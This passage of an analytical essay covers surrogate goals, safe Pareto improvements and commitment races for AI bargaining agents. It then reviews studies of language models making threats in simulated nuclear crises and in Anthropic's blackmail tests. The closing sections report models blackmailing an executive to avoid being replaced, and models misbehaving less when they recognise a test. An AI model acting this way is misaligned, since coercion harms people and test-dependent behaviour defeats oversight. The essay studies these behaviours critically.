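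The post also proposed a rule for limiting the damage when demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie, which leaves 49% for the other. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's losses increase the penalty it imposes on the other, but the shares converge to 47% each. Without the second penalty, a side would lose nothing by demanding 70%. It would get 70% from an opponent that asked for only 30%, and against one that demanded 51% it would still get 49%, as much as a more modest demand would have earned.

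Under this rule, every point of overlap destroys three points of the pie. That is tolerable for an overlap of 2 points, but if both sides demand 60%, each gets only 20%. The two AI systems with different ideas of fairness would end up with 3.75 and 2.5 units, and lose the other 3.75. They would do better with the policy of sometimes rejecting unfair demands.

The post's author soon became less confident. In a note of 13 April 2025, the author conceded that an agent might not be able to think clearly about what to demand without imagining its opponent accurately enough for the opponent to influence it, but still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. A second note, three days later, described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could decide to give in to opponents that had committed to an extreme demand before they could know that it would give in. This exception seems harmless, since it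 can't have encouraged opponents that didn't know about it, and giving in is better than fighting. But if many agents reason this way, opponents that commit blindly to extreme demands do well, which restarts the race to commit first.

Another forum user had replied that refusing an extreme demand punishes the earlier decision to become stubborn, even if the stubborn agent can no longer change. Agents that expect refusals are less likely to become stubborn in the first place. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but it requires agents to anticipate the refusals, even agents too simple to simulate their opponents. The author withdrew the claim that resisting influence is easy and still defended only the idea that the penalties could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. Safe Pareto improvements similarly aim to make a clash less harmful without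 settling who should give way.

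## Making threats less harmful: surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

In the threat game from the first section, if the threatener carries out its threat, it loses 1 and the target loses 6. The threatener doesn't want the harm for its own sake, so it would do just as well by threatening something harmless, as long as the target was equally willing to give in. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes the target's agent as willing to give in to the harmless threat as to the harmful one.

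Suppose a business owner has an AI agent that answers threats for her. She makes the agent care as much about the threatener burning its own money as about the real harm. Burning the money costs the threatener 1 point, the same as doing the real harm. The agent gives in to half of all threats, and the threatener always carries out a threat that fails.

| Threat | Owner's average payoff | Threatener's average payoff |
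|---|---|---|
| The real harm | ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−6) = −5 | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5 |
| Burning money | ½ × (−4) + ½ × 0 = −2 | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5 |

The owner's expected loss falls from 5 to 2, and the threatener is no worse off. The surrogate goal protects the owner from the threatened harm, but she still loses 4 points whenever the agent gives in to extortion.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the idea and coined the term in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Bob can then threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening to kill her. These spheres don't occur naturally, so the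 new goal hardly affects the rest of her life. She could instead care only about spheres made to carry out a threat, but she would then need a way to tell threats from ordinary trades.

People can't easily give themselves a surrogate goal, but developers might be able to give one to an AI system. Unlike a policy of refusing all threats, a surrogate goal doesn't leave the threatener worse off, so the threatener has no reason to punish anyone for adopting it.

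### Will the threatener aim at the surrogate?

In the example above, the threatener averages 1.5 from either threat, so it has no reason to choose the harmless one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) suggests that the agent could give in slightly less often to threats of real harm. If it gives in 49% of the time, the threatener averages only 1.45 from threatening real harm and does better by threatening to burn money. The drawback is that a threatener who doesn't know about the surrogate goal will still threaten real harm, and will carry it out slightly more often.

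The threatener also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. Suppose it is 90% sure, and expects the agent to ignore a threat to burn money if the goal is a bluff. It then expects the agent to give in to that threat 45% of the time. This makes the threat worth 1.25 on average, less than a threat of real harm, so it threatens the real harm. The owner can make up for this doubt by having the agent respond to a threat to burn half a point as it would to a threat of real harm. That threat is worth 0.45 × 4 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.525 to the doubtful threatener, slightly more than a threat of real harm.

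If the threatener remains unconvinced, the owner is no worse off, because her agent responds to threats of real harm as it did before. But it may be hard to convince anyone. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people learn what an agent cares about mostly by watching what it does. If the agent spends nothing on preventing platinum spheres, it seems not to care about them, but if it spends a lot, it wastes its owner's money. Alice would also have a reason to hide her new goal, since others can't exploit it if they don't know about it. An AI system whose goals outsiders can inspect would avoid both difficulties, though few systems are that transparent.

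Another difficulty is that the threatener may know more than the target about which threat it would lose less by carrying out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this case. Suppose the threatener loses either 0.5 or 1.5 by carrying out the surrogate threat, with equal probability, and only the threatener knows which. If the agent gives in to half of all threats, a threatener with the larger loss gains 1.25 on average from the surrogate threat and 1.5 from the real one, so it makes the real threat. The owner then loses 3.5 on average. If the agent instead gives in to 55% of surrogate threats, but still half of real ones, both kinds of threatener prefer the surrogate threat, and the owner's average loss falls to 2.2.

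However, threateners now average 1.75 instead of 1.5, so more of them may find it worth making threats. Threats may also become more frequent if the surrogate act is legal and the real harm isn't, as with making spheres and killing people. In the original example, where each threat leaves the owner worse off by 2 instead of 5, the surrogate goal still helps her unless threats become more than two and a half times as frequent. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that is about as attractive to threaten as the original goal and remains so as circumstances change. Platinum spheres might not remain so if mining technology made platinum cheap.

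A threatener might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making the surrogate harm unlimited, for example by having Alice dislike larger spheres more. Bob could then increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the theory with an example in which two countries both want an empty desert with oil under it. Each country appoints a delegate, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

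| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only the first demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only the second demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each delegate therefore does better with an army whatever the other does, and if both then demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries can't predict what their delegates will demand, but they can improve the result anyway:

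1. Each country tells its delegate not to raise an army, on condition that the other country gives the same instruction.
2. Each also pays its delegate as though rival demands without armies were as bad as war, so that the delegates' payoffs in that case are −3 each.
3. The delegates now face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs, so they make the same demands.
4. If they would have fought a war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome gives the countries what it would have given them before.

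The condition in step 1 is necessary because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so there is a war one time in sixteen. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both delegates were certain to demand the desert, each country would gain 4. Neither country has to estimate these probabilities to know that the new instructions won't make it worse off.

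To state the definition formally, let *G* be the original game and Π(*G*) the outcome that the delegates reach when they play it. Let *G′* be a game that uses some or all of the same actions but may give the delegates different payoffs. Let *uᵢ* be player *i*'s payoff function in the original game. Then *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, for every player *i*,

*uᵢ*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

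The inequality uses the players' original payoffs, even though the delegates act on the new ones. To prove it without knowing what the delegates will do, Oesterheld and Conitzer need assumptions about how their choices in one game relate to their choices in another. They make two:

- Delegates never choose an action that is strictly dominated, meaning that some other action does better whatever the other players do. Removing such actions from the game doesn't change what the delegates choose.
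- Once these actions are gone, delegates play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

The second assumption is doubtful for people, whose choices may depend on Schelling's focal points. A diplomat who knows that the worst result is an awkward meeting between two leaders may demand more than one who fears a war, even if both diplomats would lose the same bonus. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge focal points as a possible criticism and reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters. The first assumption can fail if the delegates can make their own commitments. A delegate could then bind herself to demanding the desert, and the commitment race from the previous section would start again among the delegates.

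Even under these assumptions, an improvement may be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they extended the approach to a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play without knowing which equilibrium they will reach.

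In the desert example, both countries have to change their instructions, but sometimes one player can make the improvement alone. Suppose two robots share a resource, which the first robot is tempted to steal and the second has to guard. They also have to choose between two projects, and their owners disagree about which is better. The first owner could forbid her robot to steal, so the second robot would no longer need to guard the resource. She would also adjust her robot's payoffs so that it bargains over the projects as before. With the payoffs in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, each owner gains at least 1 point whichever projects the robots choose.

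A sceptic might ask why an owner who can commit her robot wouldn't commit it to her favourite project instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other owner may already be determined to resist such tactics, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or to protect his reputation, but has no reason to resist a change that benefits him.

### An unfair starting point

A safe Pareto improvement preserves whatever bargain the players would otherwise have reached. If the first country's delegate would have bullied the second into giving up the desert, she still does. The blackmailer in the threat game still gets 4 points half the time. Preserving the bargain is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks the victim shouldn't have to concede anything, but it makes agreement easier, because the players don't have to settle what is fair before they stop burning money or fighting wars. A player can combine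 a surrogate goal with other measures against extortion, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for the other measures falls on the surrogate.

The theory also does not explain why players should compare a proposal only with their default. In the desert example, the first country could reject both the default and the improvement and tell its delegate to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. If the second country expected this and gave way, the first would get 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda calls this a gap in the justification, which Oesterheld himself pointed out. One way to close it is to find a change that improves on every strategy the players might have chosen, not just on one default.

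### Renegotiation and a guaranteed floor

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies this approach to programs that can read each other. In its example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the other's, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way.

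A renegotiation program makes the same opening demand but adds a fallback:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the program does whatever it would have done originally.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, the program works out what the two original programs would have done against each other.
3. If the result would be inefficient, each program proposes a replacement that leaves neither principal worse off.
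4. If the proposals match, they carry out the replacement. Otherwise they follow their original programs.

If both assistants propose the third slot as the replacement, each principal gets 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding such a fallback, provided the player is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

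The replacement could also be a simulated conflict. In the earlier example of two countries disputing a territory worth 100, a war costs each country 10. If they instead held a lottery with the same odds as the war, each would save 10. But they would have to agree on the odds, and disagreement about who would win is one reason countries fight.

Renegotiation can fail in the same way as the original bargaining. The first assistant may propose the first slot as the replacement, and the second assistant the second slot. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable results, which can depend on the other program. Suppose the first program accepts its favourite result, worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and anything that gives neither principal more than that. The second does the same with 1 and 3. The two sets overlap only in results worth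 at most 1 to each principal. A rule chosen beforehand picks an efficient result from the overlap, which here is the third slot.

This pair of payoffs, 1 and 1, is called the Pareto meet minimum, and it gives each player its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, a player whose program doesn't guarantee this minimum can switch to one that does without expecting to do worse. A more generous fallback could reward stubbornness, but this one gives a stubborn opponent no more than it could have got by conceding everything, so the opponent gains nothing by causing a breakdown.

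The floor may be quite low. In the game of Chicken from the first section, it is 2 for each driver, the same as a driver gets by swerving when the other goes straight. But if two players are dividing 10 points, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so the floor is zero for both. If they would otherwise have fought a war in which each lost 7 points, they avoid that loss, but they may still waste all 10 points. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players may have no incentive to go beyond the floor.

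Their assumptions may not hold in practice either. They assume that the players submit their programs at the same time, and that each can check how the other's program would have responded to different opponents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also points out that the published procedure offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that program renegotiates, so an opponent risks little by demanding more. The agenda suggests withholding the fallback from opponents that do this, but this fix had yet to be confirmed formally.

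### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Outsiders may be unable to verify a delegate's payoffs or read a program. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises observers can check by watching what the players do. Courts or reputation could enforce these promises, and the players wouldn't need delegates.

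The simplest such promise is to give up an action. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma bind themselves not to defect, each gets 2 instead of 1. But in games with more actions, giving one up can change how the players bargain over the rest. Under the same two assumptions as before, the promise is a safe improvement only if it meets one of two conditions. Either every remaining outcome is at least as good for everyone as every outcome they might have reached before, or the remaining game has the same structure as the old one with payoffs at least as high.

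Players can also bargain through a token game, whose moves have no effect of their own. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries that dispute part of a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. They agree that each will write "navy" or "announcement" on a slip of paper and that they will turn the slips over together. Each possible pair of words commits them to a particular lottery over real actions.

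| Choices | Payoffs if they act directly | Average payoffs from the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first chooses navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second chooses navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so the two games have the same structure and the countries should make the same choices in both. The extra value comes from outcomes they would never reach by acting directly. If one country controls the whole seaway, including the other's waters, it gets 8 and the other gets −1, a total of 7 instead of 5. If only the first country writes "navy", it gets the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and the other country gets it with probability 1/3, so their average payoffs are 5 and 2.

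But if both write "navy", they have to fight a real war with probability 1/2. (The paper gives 5/8, and so an average of −5.5, which seems to be a slip because it doesn't fit the formula.) Without the risk of war, writing "navy" would be less dangerous than sending a navy, and the countries might choose differently. Observers could easily see whether the countries kept this promise, but it is hard to believe two governments would start a war because of what they wrote on slips of paper. Both would gain by releasing each other from the agreement.

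A token game can't help in Chicken. All three outcomes without a crash are already efficient, so the new payoffs would have to leave them unchanged. But a token game can only change a player's payoffs by multiplying them all by one constant and adding another. If that leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, including the payoff for a crash. If the drivers could credibly reveal what they would have done, they could agree to replace only the crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can reveal their defaults and commit together, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game could still have an inefficient outcome after dominated actions are removed.

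### When protection leads to harder bargaining

Suppose the drivers agree that if both would have gone straight, they will both swerve and get 3 each. If they know this in advance, a driver who chooses to go straight gets 4 if the other chooses to swerve and 3 if the other chooses to go straight, while a driver who chooses to swerve gets 3 or 2. Both therefore choose to go straight. A driver who would have gone straight while the other swerved now gets 3 instead of 4, and would have done better to reject the agreement. The agreement is safe only if the drivers make their choices as though they could still crash.

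Surrogate goals have the same problem. Once the threats are to burn money, the owner would like her agent to refuse them all, since a refusal no longer hurts her. But if the threatener expects this, it will go back to threatening the real harm. So an agent that really cares about money being burned has to decide when to give in, which is why the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitments.

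The agenda considers two conditions that the other side might insist on before it takes part. Participation independence requires an agent to demand the same whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence also requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. An AI system might demand 60% of a resource from every opponent because it expects most of them to have agreed to a harmless substitute for war. If it would otherwise have demanded 50%, it meets only the first condition. Taking part doesn't raise the demand an opponent faces, but an opponent that doesn't take part now faces a higher demand and a greater risk of real war. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary.

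Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. In the agenda's example, a company strictly forbids its AI system to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed the people who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. The agenda proposes a narrow exception for this case, but letting a system change its values when nobody can supervise it is also risky.

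### A first test in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues were the first to try to give language models a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

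The researchers compared four methods:

- A plain prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to the real ones.
- A three-step method first asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, a separate prompt asked the model to rewrite it as the corresponding real threat. A third prompt then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
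- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate prompts matter because a model whose prompt shows that a threat is harmless to its user may give in less often. In the third step, the prompt contains only what looks like an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model will give in to both kinds of threat equally often.

To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses per scenario and estimated how often the model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to surrogate threats after the change with how often it had originally given in to real threats, and averaged the squared differences. If a model gave in to the real threat 40% of the time and the surrogate threat 50% of the time, the squared difference would be 0.01. They also tested for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for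 other reasons, such as a bush fire.

| Method | Match with responses to real threats | Typical change when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Poor | Just over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned first, more than 10 if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The plain prompt also changed how models responded to real threats and lowered some scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on at least one test, mostly because it refused to answer more often. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on those scores and left responses to real threats almost unchanged. Neither generally made models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it changes a model's behaviour only when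 the model detects a surrogate threat.

The difference between the two leading methods is weak evidence about which is better. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the ordinary three-step method produced valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models, from the era of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026, two years after the fine-tuning. Newer models might follow the plain prompt much better.

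The prompts partly determined how the models originally responded to threats. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that its original policy was good. It also had no threatener that could choose between the two kinds of threat, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe the agent had the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

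In these scenarios, each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart and the agent could only give in or refuse. Outside the laboratory, the two sides may disagree about which threats and responses correspond. A business could respond to negative advertisements by running positive ones, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response. A real threat may also put pressure on several people at once. If Alice's relatives don't want her to die, a death threat lets Bob pressure the whole family, while a threat to make her platinum sphere affects only Alice. Bob may then prefer the death threat even if he fully believes in her surrogate goal. Baumann suggests that related people would need related surrogate goals, but they would have to coordinate, and each might do better by choosing a different goal. For cases without a clear counterpart, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring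 how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, instead of comparing the responses one by one.

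## How language models use and answer threats

In the surrogate-goal experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues told the models always to give in to severe, credible threats and never to weak or silly ones. Their results therefore reveal little about how models respond without such instructions. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 gave the models more freedom to decide how to respond, mostly in staged crises where the models could also make threats.

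### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

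On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do, with the option of adding a conditional threat, and separately chose its real action from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn.

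Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude made 34, and Gemini made 10. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's.

The models differed more in whether they did what they had announced. The table covers all announcements, including those without a threat.

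| Model | Did roughly what it announced | Went further | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude kept to its announcement in 84% of its milder moves. In the middle of the scale, which includes nuclear threats and the first nuclear strikes, 70% of its moves went further than it had announced. This resembles the partner Leskelä warned about, who is honest until the stakes are high and then defects. But part of the pattern arises because an extreme move is more likely than a mild one to exceed any announcement.

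GPT-5.2 more often did less than it said it would. In one game, Claude used a nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 was still announcing that it might consider using one and warning of "appropriate measures". Claude privately reasoned on that turn that it could now break its opponent's resolve.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted restraint because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. But a reputation becomes less valuable as the end of a game approaches, as in the chain-store game, so a careful opponent would have trusted GPT-5.2's record less near the deadline. Payne acknowledges that only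 certain scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of the deadline can't be separated from that of the scenario's story.

Gemini came close to following Ellsberg's advice to appear irrational. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. It won only four of its 12 games against other models, and opponents rated its announcements "not credible" more than twice as often as either rival's. This is weak evidence against the advice, partly because Gemini may just have been following its briefing, which for one of the two countries described the leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

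The models also gave few assurances. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level move with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the prompts suggested that models might want to explain them. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

### Does this count against deterrence theory?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone, and that conflict came faster when both sides considered each other credible. If that were true of real crises, it would be a serious problem for deterrence theory. But several features of the study could have produced these results.

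Payne counts a threat as successful only if the opponent de-escalates. A threat meant to deter works if the opponent stays where it is, but Payne counts that as a failure. The count therefore measures what Schelling called compellence, which he expected to be harder than deterrence. Payne also doesn't compare the 27% of conditional threats that were followed by de-escalation with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, so the conditional threats may have added very little.

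The threats were also not binding, because a model could ignore its own threat on the next turn with no penalty except to its reputation. In the terms used earlier, they were announcements rather than commitments, and the theory predicts that a target will often disregard them.

The rules of the game also favour escalation. On each turn, the side that chooses the more aggressive move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that backs down alone therefore loses territory and can't be sure its opponent will stop there. Fighting wears down both armies, but territory decides the winner, and civilian deaths don't affect the score. In the threat game from the first section, the threatener loses 1 by carrying out its threat. Here it often gains by doing so, which makes many of these "threats" closer to Schelling's warnings.

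Under another rule, threats to destroy cities gain a side little territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Payne finds that models acquired credibility through action rather than words, but the game already rewarded action over words.

The prompts push in the same direction. According to one, the leader's allies would defect if the country backed down. According to another, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model ever chose one. Payne calls this puzzling and somewhat alarming. It is less puzzling given these instructions, because even a player that cared only about winning would have had little reason to concede.

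The claim that mutual credibility speeds up conflict rests on three games, in which each model played its own copy, and these games can't show that it does. The two copies of Claude found each other highly credible and reached the nuclear part of the scale on turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible but played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other, yet they reached the nuclear part of the scale on turn 1, sooner than either of the other pairs. The Claude and GPT-5.2 pairs also played different scenarios.

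The other samples are small too. All 241 of GPT-5.2's threats come from 13 games, and threats within a game are not independent. In one table, opponents de-escalated after 4 of 28 uses of nuclear weapons (14%), but the main text gives 18%.

The simulation is therefore weak evidence against deterrence theory, but better evidence of how the models behave. They made many threats they did not follow through on, and their behavior varied greatly between scenarios.

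### What a change of wording can do

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) studied a dispute between allies, based on American efforts to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions. Four of these counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave an alliance.

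In the English-language games, models escalated in 10.7% of their choices under a neutral prompt and in 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more, but the increases varied widely. On the paper's escalation index, Kimi K2.6 rose from 0.065 to 0.248, while Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 0.061 to 0.077.

This shows that the models were sensitive to how the prompt described the situation, but it doesn't show that they responded badly. A prompt that raises the possibility of coercion suggests a theme, but it also gives the players new information. Denmark has more reason to build up its forces if the United States may use pressure, so some of the increase could be sensible. The 28.6% also combines all six roles, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a threatener pressing harder and how much from targets resisting.

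When a third prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, models escalated in 10.9% of their choices, almost the same as under the neutral prompt. Adl and Williams take this as a sign that legal language can offset the effect of coercion, but they tested the two in separate prompts. Testing for an offset would require comparing prompts that mention coercion with and without the legal language.

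A more basic flaw is that the main results seem to include mock runs, in which a stand-in program supplied the answers instead of a model. The paper's own checks label 317 of the 2,572 English games as mock runs, and the reported sample size implies that these were counted. They make up about an eighth of the games, so they probably don't explain the whole difference between 10.7% and 28.6%, but they make the exact figures unreliable.

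Adl and Williams also compare the models with a simple game between the United States and Denmark, with the American payoff first.

| | Denmark accepts | Denmark resists |
|---|---|---|
| **United States offers partnership** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **United States applies pressure** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Pressure gives the United States one more point whatever Denmark does, and Denmark's best response to pressure is to accept. If both players maximised their payoffs, the United States would therefore successfully coerce Denmark. Under the neutral prompt, the models cooperated 87% of the time, more often than payoff-maximising players would in this game. But the simulation had four more players and six more actions than the game, so the comparison is loose.

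The effect of wording is easier to isolate when the facts stay fixed. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last round of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the opponent couldn't retaliate. The prompt didn't mention morality or civilians. Touchent changed only the language between versions and ran each one 30 times.

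Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese when its side was winning comfortably. In a further test with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language and scenario.

This experiment tested whether models would strike, not how they use or answer threats, but it shows that a single simulation can establish little about a model's character. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, where the opponent could strike back, yet it launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. The experiment also shows that some models give weight to things their instructions leave out. Claude gained nothing by the prompt's standard when it spared the opponent, but when it held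 back in English, it had usually mentioned moral concerns or the harm to people.

### The blackmail tests

Some of the best-known threats by language models were aimed at a person. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. Each model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, typically by threatening to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail almost disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's.

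Critics replied that the scenario was contrived. The model came across a damaging secret at just the right moment, had little time and few other ways to save itself, and may have been continuing the kind of story in which the secret gets used. Lynch and colleagues agreed that they had deliberately closed off better options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticized research on AI scheming more broadly for relying too much on anecdotes and often lacking proper controls.

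*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) suggests that models learn the whole range of human dealings from text, including coercion, and turn to coercion when people would, such as when the stakes are high and there are few ways out. This is a plausible reading of the blackmail tests, but the tests don't confirm it. Even if it is correct, the behaviour isn't harmless, because a model acting out a story can still send real emails if it has access to an email account.

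In one version of the scenario, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was just playing along with an obvious fiction. A low rate of blackmail may also mean only that a model has recognized the test.

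That possibility complicates the later results. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report that Anthropic publishes with a new model), the model rarely misbehaved in tests of this kind, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic later reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in the original test. This is an improvement on 96%, but it is stronger evidence about that one widely discussed scenario than about other situations.

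The tests measured whether models would make a threat, not how skilfully they would do it. The executive never answered, so nobody learned whether he would have given in or whether the model would have carried out its threat if he refused. A model whose main goal was to keep running had little to lose, since it expected to be replaced anyway. Blackmail would maximise its payoff if it had any chance of working. The later models' refusals therefore suggest a change in what they are willing to do, or in what they notice about the test, rather than in their strategic skill.

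### Comparison with the threat game

In the threat game, a payoff-maximising threatener that hasn't committed to carrying out its threat backs down if the target refuses. A payoff-maximising target refuses unless it thinks the threatener is more than two-thirds likely to carry out the threat.

The models in Payne's games behaved partly like this. As targets, they mostly didn't yield to non-binding threats. As a threatener, GPT-5.2 often held back from carrying out its threats. Holding back is the best choice in a threat game played once, but over many turns opponents learn to ignore the next threat. A payoff-maximising target would also give more weight to threats from an opponent that usually acts on them, so Claude's threats should have worked better than GPT-5.2's. They worked 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2's. But Claude made only 34 threats, so its true rate could be anywhere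 from about 17% to 46%, even if each threat counts as a separate observation, and we can't tell from these data whether following through helped.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling negotiation between two AI assistants. Instructing one assistant to coerce the other raised the share of runs in which it won its preferred slot from 2.7% to 53.5%, but 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting, which largely offset the gain.

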